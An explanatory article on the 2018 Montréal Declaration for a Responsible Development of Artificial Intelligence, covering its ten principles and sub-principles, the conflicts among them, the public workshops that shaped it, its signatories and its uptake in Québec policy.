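# The 2018 Montréal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence

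## What the Declaration says and how its principles fit together

The *Montréal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) is a statement of ten ethical principles for the people who build, sell, regulate and use artificial intelligence. The Université de Montréal launched it on 4 December 2018 with the Fonds de recherche du Québec, a public research funder, according to *Official Launch of the Montréal Declaration for Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), an announcement by Mila, Quebec's AI research institute. The credits list eighteen drafters, most of them professors of philosophy, law, computer science, design and public health at Quebec universities. The group, called Montréal Declaration Responsible AI, started from a draft built on seven values and revised it after public workshops.

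The Montréal Declaration has three aims: to set out an ethical framework for developing and deploying AI, to guide the digital transition so that everyone benefits from it, and to open a national and international forum for discussing how AI could become equitable, inclusive and ecologically sustainable. It addresses any person, organisation or company that wishes to take part in responsible AI development, including people who want to contest a bad project or alert the public to one. It also addresses politicians, both elected and appointed.

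The Declaration imposes no legal duties, contains no penalties and sets up no body to enforce it. Marc-Antoine Dilhac, the philosopher who co-directed the work, told Canada's House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics in May 2019 that it was "not binding" and compared it in this respect to the Helsinki Declaration on bioethics (*Evidence*, 2019). He said its purpose was to guide standards, legislation and regulation. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who also helped draft it, likewise wrote in The Conversation that the principles should form a basis for new rules. In *Responsible AI*, the legal scholar Jennifer Raso (2024) places the Declaration in a "public law-like" movement of self-regulation that is neither quite private nor quite public.

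### The ten principles

Each principle opens with one general sentence, followed by numbered requirements called sub-principles. For example, 9.5 is the fifth sub-principle of the ninth principle. Most sub-principles concern an "artificial intelligence system" (AIS), the Declaration's term for any computing system that uses AI algorithms, whether software, a connected object or a robot.

The well-being principle asks that AIS increase the well-being of all sentient beings, including animals. An AIS may cause ill-being if this leads to greater well-being that people could not achieve otherwise (1.4). Respect for autonomy means giving people more control over their lives. Public institutions must not use AIS to promote or discredit a particular idea of the good life (2.3), and designs must not create dependence by capturing attention or by imitating human traits so well that users mistake the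 machine for a person (2.6). The privacy principle protects people from intrusion by AIS and by any system that collects and stores data. People keep a right to disconnect (3.3) and may donate their data to research (3.7).

Solidarity, the fourth principle, concerns the bonds among people and between generations. Dilhac told the committee that other documents of this kind do not include this principle. AIS should not replace people in work that depends on a good human relationship (4.3). More unusually, the principle also discourages cruelty towards robots that look or act like humans or animals (4.5). Democratic participation, the longest of the ten principles, requires systems to be intelligible and open to public scrutiny. When a system's decision affects someone's life, quality of life or reputation, that person should get a justification in language they understand, in the same form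 that a human decision-maker would owe them (5.2).

The equity principle begins by banning designs that create or reproduce discrimination (6.1). It goes much further in 6.5, which would recognise what users do online as labour that creates value. The diversity inclusion principle aims to keep open the range of lives people can lead. It forbids locking individuals into a profile drawn from their past data (7.4) and calls for enough variety among services to prevent monopolies (7.6).

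Under the principle of prudence, everyone involved in AI development should anticipate harmful uses and take steps against them, such as planning for research that has both beneficial and harmful uses (8.1). The principle of responsibility is meant to stop people from using machines to avoid blame. Only human beings can be held responsible for decisions that follow from an AIS's recommendations (9.1), and only human beings may decide to kill (9.3). The principle of sustainable development requires "strong" environmental sustainability, by which the Declaration means that manufactured capital cannot make up for lost natural resources. The aim for data centres and other equipment must be the greatest energy efficiency over their whole life cycle (10.1).

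The ten principles have, in order, 5, 6, 8, 6, 10, 7, 6, 5, 5 and 4 sub-principles, for a total of 62. Dilhac told the committee there were 60, presumably rounding. The copy on the project's website, Montréal Declaration Responsible AI's *The Montréal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence*, has copying errors. It also has 62 sub-principles, but only because a duplicate of one autonomy requirement replaces the missing 2.3, on public institutions.

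The 62 sub-principles vary in force. Some use "must", some use "should", and a few use weaker wording, such as "it is prudent to". The glossary does not explain the difference. It matters below because sub-principles that are in tension with each other often differ in force.

### The rules for reading them

The Declaration begins its list of ten principles with a short set of rules for handling conflicts between them. The order of the principles is not a ranking, but a reader may give one more weight than another, or treat it as more relevant, depending on the circumstances. Readers must interpret the principles consistently, so that no conflict stops them from being applied. As a general rule, one principle's field of application marks the limit of another's. Different interpretations are acceptable as long as they are coherent. The preamble adds that coherence should be judged by the protection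 and fuller realisation of fundamental human capacities, with attention to the social, cultural, political and legal setting.

Dilhac told the committee, as an example, that privacy is generally a matter of human dignity but may count for less for medical purposes if two conditions are met. The use of the data must help improve patients' health, which applies the well-being principle. Each individual must also consent to the collection and use of their data, a condition Dilhac assigned to the autonomy principle.

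Suppose a hospital wants to train a diagnostic system on its patients' records. If the system would improve care and the patients agree, both of Dilhac's conditions are met and health takes priority over privacy. If the hospital wants to sell the same records to an advertiser, the patients' agreement is not enough, because nobody's health improves. A harder case is a hospital with twenty years of old records, a very promising system, and no practical way to ask the patients. The health condition is met, but the consent condition is not. Because Dilhac requires both, privacy still applies in full, however large the medical benefit.

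The result is sensible, but it does not follow from the text alone. The reading rules allow the weight of privacy to vary, but the two conditions came from Dilhac. Another reader, thinking of an epidemic, could propose a large public benefit and strict confidentiality as the conditions, leave out consent, and claim to be just as coherent. That reader would have to reconcile this reading with 3.4, which bars preference profiles made to influence people without their free and informed consent. The word "consent" appears nowhere else in the 62 sub-principles, and 3.4 falls under privacy, not autonomy. The example is therefore less of a conflict than it first appears, because a patient who agrees to share data is exercising the control that the privacy principle already grants (3.6). Perhaps only the guarantee of anonymity in 3.5 is set aside, because a doctor has to know whose scan it is.

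Dilhac also concluded that privacy rules will differ between sectors, such as medicine and banking. On this view, the Declaration is a starting point from which others write detailed standards. Critics object that such principles are too vague to guide anyone. The next two cases concern the narrower question of whether the reading rules settle a conflict when the wording is fairly definite.

### A reliable system that fails 400 times in 1,000

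Under sub-principle 9.5, if an AIS has caused harm but "is proven to be reliable" and people used it as intended, it is not reasonable to blame those involved in its development or use. This rule depends heavily on the glossary's definition of "reliable". A system is reliable when it performs the task it was designed for in the expected way, and reliability is a probability of success between 51% and 100%, "strictly superior to chance".

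Suppose a tool that sorts claims for a welfare benefit into valid and invalid gets 400 of 1,000 claims wrong. Its success rate is 60%, which is above 51%, so the tool is reliable. If the agency used it for the purpose its makers intended, 9.5 applies, and neither the makers nor the agency is to blame for any of the 400 errors. The same would hold for 490 errors.

The requirement of proof does not help much. With 1,000 cases and a success rate of 60%, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 1,000), about 1.5 percentage points, so the true rate very probably lies between 57% and 63%, entirely above the threshold. The maker could therefore submit this record as proof of reliability, even though it includes 400 failures.

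The 51% threshold is also odd because it is just above chance only when there are two equally likely answers. With ten equally likely categories, guessing would be right 10% of the time. A system that was right 45% of the time would be doing well, but would count as unreliable under the glossary's definition. Conversely, if one claim in a hundred is fraudulent, a program that never detects fraud is right 99% of the time and would count as reliable.

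The French version, *La Déclaration de Montréal pour un développement responsable de l'intelligence artificielle* (2018), has the same range of 51% to 100%, so the range does not appear to be a translation error. The French wording of 9.5 differs slightly, with "usage normal" (normal use) where the English has use as intended, and a reference to imputing *la faute* (fault) to the people involved. This suggests a milder reading, in which the makers are not at fault but may still have to explain the errors and put them right. Many legal systems do compensate people for harm without finding anyone at fault. However, the responsibility principle does not mention compensation, and its general sentence is that AIS must not lessen human responsibility, which is hard to reconcile with a rule that clears everyone after 400 wrong decisions.

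The prudence principle may repair this. Under 8.3, an AIS must meet "strict reliability, security, and integrity requirements" before it goes on the market, and the tests must be open to the relevant public authorities. A requirement that a system could meet by barely beating a coin toss would not be strict in any ordinary sense. The rule of coherent interpretation therefore gives good grounds for reading 8.3 as requiring more than 51%, and as limiting 9.5 so that blame lifts only for systems that have met the strict requirements. On this reading, the benefits tool almost certainly fails 8.3, and its makers cannot use 9.5 to avoid blame.

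This is the best reading available, but it leaves gaps. The condition in 9.5 is that the system be reliable, with no mention of the tests in 8.3, so the reader has to supply the link and disregard the glossary. Nor does 8.3 give a figure or specify who should choose one. It also covers only systems placed on the market. If an agency builds a tool for its own staff and never puts it on the market, the strict requirements do not apply, but the protection from blame does.

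Dilhac's answers to the committee suggest another way out. Asked about regulation, Dilhac said that reliability in the prudence principle means the reliability of the whole system, not only of the algorithm, and that the system includes how people use the data and what control they keep over its decisions. This changes the calculation in the benefits case. If caseworkers review every claim, catch 300 of the 400 errors and introduce none of their own, the whole system fails 100 times in 1,000 and is 90% reliable. If they approve whatever appears on the screen, it stays at 60%. Dilhac's point is a good one, and it fits 9.2, under which a human being should make the final decision in matters like these. (The English version adds "where time and circumstance permit", an exception that the French lacks.) But measuring the whole system still leaves the pass mark at 51%.

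Marchildon, Jacob and Marcoux (2021) seem to have avoided the problem when they turned the principles into a working tool. Their *Ethical reflection guide on AIS* contains a questionnaire for development teams that follows the ten principles in order. On reliability, they ask only whether the system has "mechanisms to ensure reliability", with answers from "a lot" to "no". On responsibility, they ask whether humans make or validate the final decisions, whether humans are responsible for them, and whether the team can trace the parts of the system in case of legal action. They set no threshold, and none of their questions corresponds to the lifting of blame.

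### Open research and a restricted model

The other conflict is between openness and caution. AI research "should remain open and accessible to all", according to 5.10. Under 8.2, however, it is prudent to restrict the public dissemination of an algorithm and open access to it when misuse is highly probable and would endanger public health or safety.

Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to limit access to a new AI model is a good test of the Declaration's principles, although the company did not refer to the Declaration. On 7 April the American developer of the Claude models announced in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that it did not plan to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available. The model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled humans. It had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Of those Anthropic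 described in detail, the model had found nearly all without human steering. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Anthropic gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could repair their systems before others acquired similar abilities.

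The conditions of 8.2 look satisfied. Hospitals and power grids run on the software in question, so misuse would endanger public safety. Criminals and states already attack such targets, so misuse of a freely available model would be close to certain. The French text requires the danger to be serious, and it applies the high probability to that danger instead of to the misuse. This somewhat different test is better, because somebody will misuse nearly any popular tool. Mythos Preview arguably meets it too, because it had chained together flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the software on most of the world's servers, in a way that would give an attacker complete control of a machine. The evidence for all this came at first from the company that decided to restrict the model. Willison (2026), an independent developer, wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing* on the day of the announcement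 that the restriction "sounds necessary to me".

Under the Declaration's reading rules, 5.10 should apply only up to the point where 8.2 takes over. That boundary is fairly easy to draw here, because the caution in 8.2 concerns the algorithm, while the openness in 5.10 concerns research. Anthropic published technical details of some flaws that developers had already fixed. For many others it published a cryptographic hash, a kind of digital fingerprint that reveals nothing now but will later prove what the company knew, and it promised the details once a fix was in place. It also undertook to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned. Anthropic thus published findings that no longer help an attacker without releasing the model, which is about what a coherent reading of the two sub-principles would recommend.

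The Declaration does not fit this case perfectly. Anthropic restricted the use of a running model, while 8.2, written in 2018, concerns access to an algorithm, so applying it here means extending it, though in an obvious way. Independent researchers outside the chosen organisations could not examine the model at all, which is a real loss under 5.10. The partners also included many of the largest technology companies, which is uncomfortable given 7.6, on monopolies.

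More important, the Declaration attaches a condition to secrecy. Under 5.3, the code of every algorithm, including a company's, "must always be accessible" to the competent authorities and stakeholders so that they can check it. This is the strongest of the three demands, because neither 5.10 nor 8.2 contains a "must", and nothing in 8.2 suspends it. Anthropic reported continuing discussions with US officials about what Mythos Preview could do and offered to help governments assess the risks, but such talks don't let an authority inspect the code. A strict reader could therefore approve of keeping the model from the public and still find that the company owed regulators more than it had announced.

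The sub-principles also leave open how long a restriction should last. Anthropic loosened this one in June, when it extended access to about 150 more organisations after the first partners had found over 10,000 serious flaws (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). In October it opened three tiers of access to security professionals who qualify, which also cover the later Mythos 5.1. This is consistent with the rule of variable weight, since openness regains its weight as developers repair the flaws, safeguards improve and the danger shrinks. But a faster schedule, or a much slower one, would be equally consistent with the rule. The reading rules identify the relevant considerations and indicate roughly how to weigh them, which they don't do for the benefits tool, but the timing remains a matter of judgement.

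Close reading can't establish whether anyone reasons this way when using the Declaration, and even a signature is weak evidence that they do. For *Rapport sur la mise en pratique de la notion de responsabilité*, Alexandre Bretel (2023) contacted nearly 150 organisations that had signed and interviewed about ten of them on how they apply the responsibility principle. One signatory held that the designers of an algorithm should answer for every consequence of its actions, which is close to the opposite of 9.5.

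## How the public deliberation worked and what its record shows

The organisers based part of the Declaration's authority on how they wrote it. Montréal Declaration Responsible AI named three advantages of deliberating with the public: it would mediate controversies about AI, improve the quality of reflection, and make the proposals more legitimate. Dilhac gave the parliamentary committee three slightly different reasons, in testimony reproduced on openparliament.ca. He said that AI concerns everyone, so democracy requires that everyone get an opportunity to speak about it. Second, its dilemmas involve many values, and in a diverse society experts can clarify them but must design the solutions with citizens. Third, only a participatory process can sustain public trust, although he added that participation alone is not enough.

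These reasons have different requirements. An open invitation is enough to give people an opportunity to speak. Designing solutions together requires that citizens be able to change what the experts wrote. Trust requires this too, and people who did not take part must be able to see that it happened.

### From the forum to the final text

The Université de Montréal held a forum on the socially responsible development of AI on 2 and 3 November 2017. About 400 people from AI, universities and government attended (Travers, *Montreal Forum Tackles Ethics in AI*, 2017). The forum ended with the release of a draft declaration, which experts in ethics, law, public policy and AI had built around seven values: well-being, autonomy, justice, privacy, knowledge, democracy and responsibility. The next stage, which the organisers called "co-construction", was to revise this draft through workshops with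 citizens, experts and interested parties.

After a few talks in January, the workshops began on 16 February 2018 with a weekend for about thirty students, according to Université de Montréal's *Co-construction activities (2017-2018)*. Over the next ten weeks the team ran eight "citizen cafés" in public libraries in Montréal, Laval, Sainte-Julie and Québec City. It also held workshops at an arts centre in Montréal and a museum in Québec City, two sessions in an undergraduate course on ethics and internal security, and a discussion at Haïti House.

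People who preferred to write could fill in a 35-question online questionnaire or send in a document. By June, 85 people had completed the questionnaire and the team had received 15 briefs, articles and reports, according to the slides for Université de Montréal's *Dévoilement des premiers résultats des délibérations citoyennes* (2018), the public presentation of the first results. Others organised their own discussions. *AI Ethics*, an event notice from the local discussion group Montreal AI Governance, Ethics & Safety, announces an evening on the responsibility value, with fifty minutes in small groups and half an hour for reporting back.

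The team presented its first results on 14 June 2018. In the autumn it met professionals from the arts, held a workshop in Paris, and joined a retreat where about 50 elected union officials and union employees discussed AI and work. The final text followed on 4 December, with ten principles and, by Dilhac's count, 35 public policy recommendations. The recommendations cover algorithmic governance, digital literacy, the digital inclusion of diversity, and ecological sustainability. By the organisers' dates, the process took thirteen months from forum to launch, with workshops in about eight of them, rather than the two years of consultations Raso describes.

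### What happened at a table

At the start of a workshop, the scientific directors explained what AI is, which ethical issues it raises, and what they expected of the participants. People then split into groups of 5 to 8, each with a facilitator, and received a prospective scenario, a short story set in Quebec in 2025. The team had written 18 scenarios for five sectors: health, education, justice, the smart city and work.

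Each group first discussed which ethical problems the 2025 situation would raise and sorted them under the draft's values. It then proposed measures for 2018 to 2020 that could prevent or reduce those problems. Finally, the group wrote the front page of an imaginary 2020 newspaper reporting that one of the proposed measures was in place.

The discussion of one smart-city scenario shows the whole sequence. In the scenario, Montréal has put up safety barriers along roads where self-driving cars may travel at 50 km/h, to meet its goal of zero accidents, and cyclists are complaining about their share of the street. Under autonomy, participants asked whether AI would limit freedom of movement. Under democracy and justice, they asked whether street layouts would differ between poor and rich districts. They also asked whether hackers could take over a fleet of cars, a concern recorded under "security",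 which was not one of the seven values. Their front page, dated 15 March 2020, announced a training programme in public libraries about living with self-driving vehicles. The programme included algorithm tuning and how to join the city's decision-making committee.

Université de Montréal's *About the Montréal Declaration on Responsible AI* describes an education scenario in which an elementary school teacher works with an AI called AlterEgo, which can detect children with learning disabilities and recommend ways of teaching them. Participants wanted to know how long the school had been collecting data on its pupils, who had access to it, and whether a child would have to live with the same profile throughout school. They thought the risk of discrimination was very real. They selected the proposal that professionals, pupils and parents must all understand the consequences of using data, which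 makes training in digital literacy crucial.

This proposal is reasonable, but it does not answer the questions. A parent who has taken the training will know what to ask the school, but the school can still keep the profile for ten years. A deletion date or a rule on access would have dealt with the worry directly.

Something similar happened in a health scenario about Soline, an elderly woman with dementia. Her robot, Vigilo, prepares her pills, talks with her, and lets her family check every interaction. Participants asked whether Soline really wants her family to know everything. The published proposal was for research programmes to support open-source algorithms, to lower costs and increase transparency, which would not protect Soline's privacy. The university published only one example from each of these tables, so other proposals may have addressed the problems more directly. But the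 published examples suggest that the method was better at identifying problems than at solving them, perhaps unsurprisingly, since the participants were strangers who had only a few hours together.

### Fifteen workshops, over twenty events, five hundred people

The project's website reports 15 workshops over three months, while Dilhac told the committee there were over 20 events in eight months. These counts are compatible, and both sources report more than 500 participants. The university's list contains 14 workshops, cafés and discussions between 16 February and 27 April. The French leaflet on the June results, Université de Montréal's *Les délibérations en un coup d'œil* (2018), uses "une quinzaine" (about fifteen), which probably became an exact 15 on the English page.

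Dilhac's figure of "over 20" covers a longer period and a wider range of events. The 14 sessions, a February lecture, the June presentation and four autumn events add up to 20. Brussels, which Dilhac mentioned but which is not on the list, brings the total to 21. At least three of the 21 were presentations to an audience, so the figure includes events that were not deliberations.

The number of participants is more puzzling. The organisers were already reporting over 500 in June, before the union retreat and the other autumn sessions, so the later total should have been higher. *The Montréal Declaration* (Bengio, 2018) also mentions "about 500 people", but those are the people who attended the signing in December. The June results also come from 45 tables: 12 on health, 11 on the smart city, 9 on education, 8 on justice and policing, and 5 on work. The website suggests that each table had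 5 to 8 people, which would make a total of 225 to 360. Either many tables were larger than that, or the organisers counted people whose discussions were not included in the results.

Even 360 people is a respectable number for conversations of this length, but they were not a random sample of Quebec. They were people who came to a library on a weekend to talk about AI, students whose course included a session, and members of interested organisations. Their views can show which concerns come up when people discuss AI seriously, but not how common those concerns are in the population. The uneven split between sectors also affects the totals, since health had more than twice as many tables as work.

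### From seven values to ten principles

Five of the seven values were kept as principles, three of them (autonomy, privacy and democracy) under longer names. Justice and knowledge no longer have their own headings. Solidarity, equity, diversity inclusion, prudence and sustainable development are new. The June results fall between the two lists and make the comparison more informative.

| Draft value, November 2017 | Organisers' report, June 2018 | Principle, December 2018 |
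|---|---|---|
| Well-being | Present in discussions at all tables | Well-being |
| Autonomy | Very often a priority | Respect for autonomy |
| Privacy | Third most frequent priority | Protection of privacy and intimacy |
| Responsibility | Most frequent priority | Responsibility |
| Democracy | Possible separate principle of transparency | Democratic participation, including intelligibility |
| Justice | Possible split into diversity and equity | Equity; diversity inclusion |
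| Knowledge | A priority at some tables | No heading; digital literacy is now under autonomy |
| None | Possible new principle or theme: environment | Sustainable development |
| None | Possible principle of prudence | Prudence |
| None | Many concerns about relations between humans and AI | Solidarity |

The two lists alone prove very little, because the same group of experts was behind both and could have changed its mind for other reasons. The June leaflet is better evidence because, six months before the launch, the organisers were already attributing to participants the concerns that later became four of the five new principles. They could not have made up this origin after the text was finished. Solidarity is harder to trace, since the leaflet does not propose it as a principle, but participants did ask for good human relationships between professionals and the people they serve, which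 sub-principle 4.3 now protects.

Several sub-principles also resemble what participants asked for. Most wanted the final decision to remain with a human, as in 9.2, and the great majority wanted to prevent monopolies, as in 7.6. The AlterEgo group feared a permanent profile, a concern close to 7.4, which mentions education.

Still, this resemblance does not show that the participants influenced the final text. The organisers wrote the scenarios, and a story about software that labels children is almost certain to produce a discussion of labelling. They also sorted the comments and wrote the summary. Their full report includes an overview of international recommendations on AI ethics from 2018, and a concern for the environment or for fairness could have come from those recommendations. Nor did the participants' priorities determine the headings. Knowledge lost its heading even though tables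 ranked it as a priority, while democracy kept one even though it is missing from the ranking in the leaflet's text.

Most likely, the workshops gave the drafters reasons to expand the list of principles, and the drafters decided how. Bengio wrote that the Declaration went through several versions. Comparing those versions with the notes from the workshop tables and an explanation of each change would show much more about the workshops' influence than the headings alone.

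The final declaration differs markedly from what participants wanted in one respect: it has no legal force. All the tables agreed on three kinds of solution: legal provisions, training for everyone, and independent bodies to oversee AI. Some participants favoured coercive measures to limit the influence of companies. But governments were free to ignore the recommendations published with the declaration in December. Dilhac would presumably answer that the principles were meant to prepare the way for legislation, and that a university cannot pass laws. Even so, a participant who had asked for a law could fairly feel that the main demand had not been met.

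### Who took part, and could they disagree?

Bengio described the Declaration as the product of "vast consensus", with "all forms of expertise" included. Raso disputes both claims, arguing that the public record does not establish who exactly participated, what sort of dialogue took place, what information reached the people leading the consultation, or how far participants could dissent. Raso compares the consultation unfavourably with ordinary rule-making, in which officials and civil society argue over successive drafts.

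The objection is partly too strong. The June 2018 slides have a section on participants' profiles, so the organisers had collected at least some information about who came. The dated list of events includes the venues and several of the groups involved, and the published excerpts give some idea of the conversations. None of this is a transcript or a list of participants, and a list of names would raise privacy problems. A breakdown of each session's participants by age, income, occupation and origin would meet most of the concern.

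Raso is more convincing on dissent. The leaflet reports what "the majority" or "the great majority" of participants thought, but rarely what the others thought. The set question also narrowed the range of answers. The slides define the aim of the exercise as finding out how to deploy AI responsibly in Quebec, and the AlterEgo story begins with the system already in the classroom. Participants who believed that schools should not use such software at all could say so, but the next step was to propose measures for a responsible rollout, and rejecting the software did not fit that task well. Participants still pressed the point to some extent by asking to be free to refuse AI tools without risking social exclusion, which the organisers reported as part of the autonomy value.

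Raso also says that the team, which combined several disciplines, lacked experts in race and disability studies, media studies, and science and technology studies, fields that have long been critical of technological systems. The wider project was somewhat more varied than the list of eighteen drafters. It included a doctoral student in communication, and it consulted a diversity coordinator and a coordinator of patient partnerships, among other experts. None of them is credited with expertise in race or disability studies. This gap could have mattered in the AlterEgo case. Before anyone discussed who may see the data, a disability scholar might well have questioned the premise that software should sort children into those with and without a disability.

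Some members of the team had ties to industry. The Declaration's credits identify Joëlle Pineau, a McGill computer scientist, as director of Facebook's AI lab in Montréal. They list only academic and research posts for Bengio, but the Montreal Statement from Sustainability in the Digital Age also describes him as co-founder of the company Element AI. These ties are awkward given Dilhac's warning to the committee that industry must stop wanting to write the ethical principles in place of citizens and experts, because this can undermine public trust.

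Two of the eighteen drafters had company roles, but that does not make the Declaration an industry document. It contains demands that a social media company would hardly have proposed, such as recognising users' online activity as labour (6.5) and avoiding techniques that capture attention (2.6). It also contains a provision that any developer would welcome, which lifts blame from the developers of reliable systems (9.5). It is not known who proposed each of these provisions. The credits could easily have included a fuller statement of interests, and Dilhac's own argument about trust is a good reason for one.

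The process was still unusually open for its field. *Artificial intelligence ethics has a black box problem* (Bélisle-Pipon, Monteferrante and colleagues, 2023) examined 47 major AI ethics documents for information on how they were produced. Only 38% (about 18) reported any engagement with stakeholders, 9% (about 4) involved citizens, and 15% reported a method for developing their ethical content. By the same criteria, the Declaration would be among the few that involved citizens, and its organisers described their workshop method in some detail.

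The study also found that documents developed with stakeholder engagement gave more comprehensive guidance that was easier to apply. This correlation is encouraging for the Montréal approach, but engagement may not be the cause. An organisation with the money and patience to run fifteen workshops probably also has enough of both to write a thorough document.

The project's website names Lise Gauvin, dean of the university's school of public health, as leader of a team evaluating the process and its impact. The full report does not include an evaluation. Its six parts cover the method, international recommendations, the winter workshops, the autumn activities, the online responses and the priority projects. Without an evaluation, the claim that deliberation improved the Declaration rests mainly on the organisers' own account.

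## Who signed the Declaration and where it has been used

The Declaration has no legal force, so it can change what people do only if organisations and governments choose to adopt it. The most visible sign that some have is the list of signatories on the project's website, *The organizations and companies that signed the declaration*. The list had 306 names in 2026, up from 277 in an earlier copy of the page.

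The Montréal Declaration website features fifteen of the signatories, including the City of Montréal, the Université de Montréal's hospital, Québec's financial regulator, the research institutes Mila and IVADO, several universities, and the AI hub of the Tecnológico de Monterrey in Mexico. The full list is more varied and includes Québec's privacy commission, the National Research Council of Canada, the professional orders of notaries and physiotherapists, and Alloprof, which helps schoolchildren with homework.

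Of 75 of the 306 entries in the list of organizations and companies that signed the Declaration, 50 are Canadian, most of them apparently from Québec, and 9 are French. The other 16 come from places as far apart as Benin, Tanzania, Indonesia and Hong Kong. Private companies account for 38 of the 75, and many of these look small, such as consultancies and a language-services business named after its owner. These proportions are only a rough guide to the whole list, because signatures may well have arrived in clusters. Six of the nine French entries, for example, come from a single page of the French version of Déclaration de Montréal's *Les organismes et entreprises signataires de la Déclaration*.

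Individuals can also sign the Declaration. Its website lists them separately as "signatory citizens", but the signing page, *The signatories of the declaration*, does not give a total.

Only one of the fifteen featured signatories is a private company, a Canadian firm called Imagia that applies AI to health. None of the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models is featured. The organisers would probably have displayed a name like Google or OpenAI if they had it, but its absence is only weak evidence that no such company signed. Joëlle Pineau of Facebook helped draft the Declaration, but that did not commit the company to anything.

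### What a signature commits an organisation to

People can sign the Declaration as citizens or on behalf of an organisation. An organisation supplies a contact person and that person's job title, along with its type, mission and address, as Mila's entry on the Montreal Declaration list shows. The signing page mentions no duty to report, no audit and no procedure for removing a signatory that ignores the principles.

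The total is therefore a weak measure of support, and some of the entries are odd. The earlier copy had separate entries for "Prologue.AI" and "Prologue AI", both Canadian private companies, and classed the Québec Liberal Party as a government institution. The current list includes a Moroccan organisation named only as "Prof" and the "Embassy of the Republic of Užupis to Munich". Užupis is a district of Vilnius, Lithuania, whose residents declared it an independent republic in 1997, though no state recognises it.

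Removing every doubtful entry would probably still leave close to 300 entries. A more serious weakness is that a financial regulator and a one-person consultancy each count as one signatory. The public list also omits signature dates, so a reader can't tell whether an organisation signed in the excitement of the launch or after years of trying to apply the principles.

A signature also does not show whether the Declaration influenced a signatory's later policies. For example, the Ville de Montréal (2024) announced a strategy for adopting AI and explained that it had to govern data practices because data are the raw material of AI systems, a conclusion it might have reached without the Declaration.

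Companies making a public commitment can also choose among several texts. Canada's federal government has its own voluntary code for advanced generative AI, which produces text or images. Eight organisations, including IBM and the Canadian IT firm CGI, joined it at the same time, according to Gouvernement du Canada's *Plus d'organisations adoptent le code de conduite volontaire en matière d'IA*. A large firm can therefore show goodwill without signing the Declaration, and its absence from one list is weak evidence of its views.

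### Telling influence from coincidence

The Declaration's influence on other documents is easier to check than its influence on conduct, as long as stronger evidence is given more weight. The best evidence is a later document that names the Declaration or adopts part of it. Shared people or funders are weaker evidence, since someone who worked on the Declaration may not bring its ideas to another body. Resemblance is the weakest, because by 2019 there were dozens of statements of AI principles, and nearly all of them mentioned privacy, fairness and responsibility.

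### Québec

Québec has the strongest links to the Declaration. The day before its launch, the province announced an observatory on the social effects of AI, now called Obvia. Rémi Quirion, Québec's chief scientist and head of the fund that co-launched the Declaration, predicted that the observatory would build on the Declaration's principles. At that point, the two were linked through people involved in both.

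Obvia's ethical reflection guide, by Marchildon and colleagues, is a clear later case of adoption. It groups 41 questions under the Declaration's ten principles. For each question, a development team ticks one of six answers and then writes down measures for improvement. An organisation not named in the guide commissioned it. The French version dates from October 2021 and the English translation from October 2025.

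Suppose a credit union is building an assistant that answers members' questions and suggests loans. Question 3.3 is whether the system can build preference profiles to influence users' behaviour without their consent. If the assistant learns which members tend to borrow after a bad week and times its offers accordingly, the truthful answer is "a lot". Sub-principle 3.4 prohibits this, so the team has recorded a breach of the Declaration. The team can then enter suggestions on the form, such as asking for consent first, but the form has no instruction to stop.

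Question 4.4 is whether the system can replace employees whose tasks involve interacting with other people. This is broader than sub-principle 4.3, which protects work that depends on a good human relationship. A clerk who reads out account balances interacts with people, but a member about to lose a house needs an adviser far more than a clerk. The question might lead the team back to the distinction in 4.3, so that they tick "somewhat" and propose that the assistant pass anyone in financial trouble to an adviser.

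Question 5.3, on whether citizens can deliberate on the system's social parameters, objectives and limits, is harder to use. The Declaration applies this requirement to systems with a significant impact on people, while the guide includes the question for every team. A loan assistant probably has such an impact, but most lenders would still have to tick "no", and they seem unlikely to hold a public meeting because of a questionnaire.

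A team also can't add its answers up to a score, because "a lot" is the worrying answer to nine of the 41 questions, including the ones on discrimination and isolation, and the reassuring answer to most of the others. This may be an advantage, because a total would let a team offset a privacy problem with an energy saving. The guide is evidence of the Declaration's influence in that researchers adopted the Declaration's structure and at least one organisation wanted help applying it. It contains no completed questionnaires, so it can't show whether any team changed a design.

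An industry day on responsible AI in June 2024 continued the effort to apply the principles. According to *Action IA* (2024), a summary that the participants wrote together, the programme included a talk on putting the Declaration into practice and another by the video-game company Ubisoft. This is another example of the Declaration being cited, but Quirion's fund, the Fonds de recherche du Québec, paid for the summary.

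The Secrétariat du Conseil du trésor's *Stratégie d'intégration de l'intelligence artificielle dans l'administration publique 2021-2026* (2021), the provincial government's strategy for using AI in the public service, cites the Declaration at length. It takes all seven of its definitions from the Declaration, including those of AI, AIS and algorithm. It also summarises the Declaration's aims and lists its ten principles.

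The government then set five principles. The first is that better services and administrative performance, including lower costs and shorter delays, should guide the use of AI. The fifth is that the administration should draw on Québec's AI expertise. Neither has a counterpart among the Declaration's ten principles, but two of the others come closer. Under one, decisions that may affect citizens' rights stay under the final control of a human, much as in 9.2. Under the other, equity and privacy "ne peuvent être compromis" (cannot be compromised). Taken literally, this is stricter than the Declaration, whose reading rules allow the weight of privacy to vary. The strategy thus used the Declaration's vocabulary and treated its principles as background.

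The Conseil de l'innovation du Québec (2023) still described the Declaration as a guide for many actors, but added that the large-scale application of such instruments was in question.

The province then wrote rules with more force. In June 2024 the minister responsible for digital affairs issued a statement of principles for public bodies, and the order (Gazette officielle du Québec, 2024) provides that the government may verify compliance under an existing law. A second order, *Arrêté numéro 2025-02 du ministre de la Cybersécurité et du Numérique* (Gazette officielle du Québec, 2025), replaced the statement with a new edition on 3 December 2025.

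The new edition, the Ministère de la Cybersécurité et du Numérique's *Énoncé de principes pour une utilisation responsable de l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), has twelve principles. It resembles the Declaration but never names it. Indirect influence is plausible, since the same government had summarised the Declaration's ten principles in 2021, but the text contains no direct evidence of it. The province also took its definition of AI from the Declaration in 2021, but by 2025 it was using the definition of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD).

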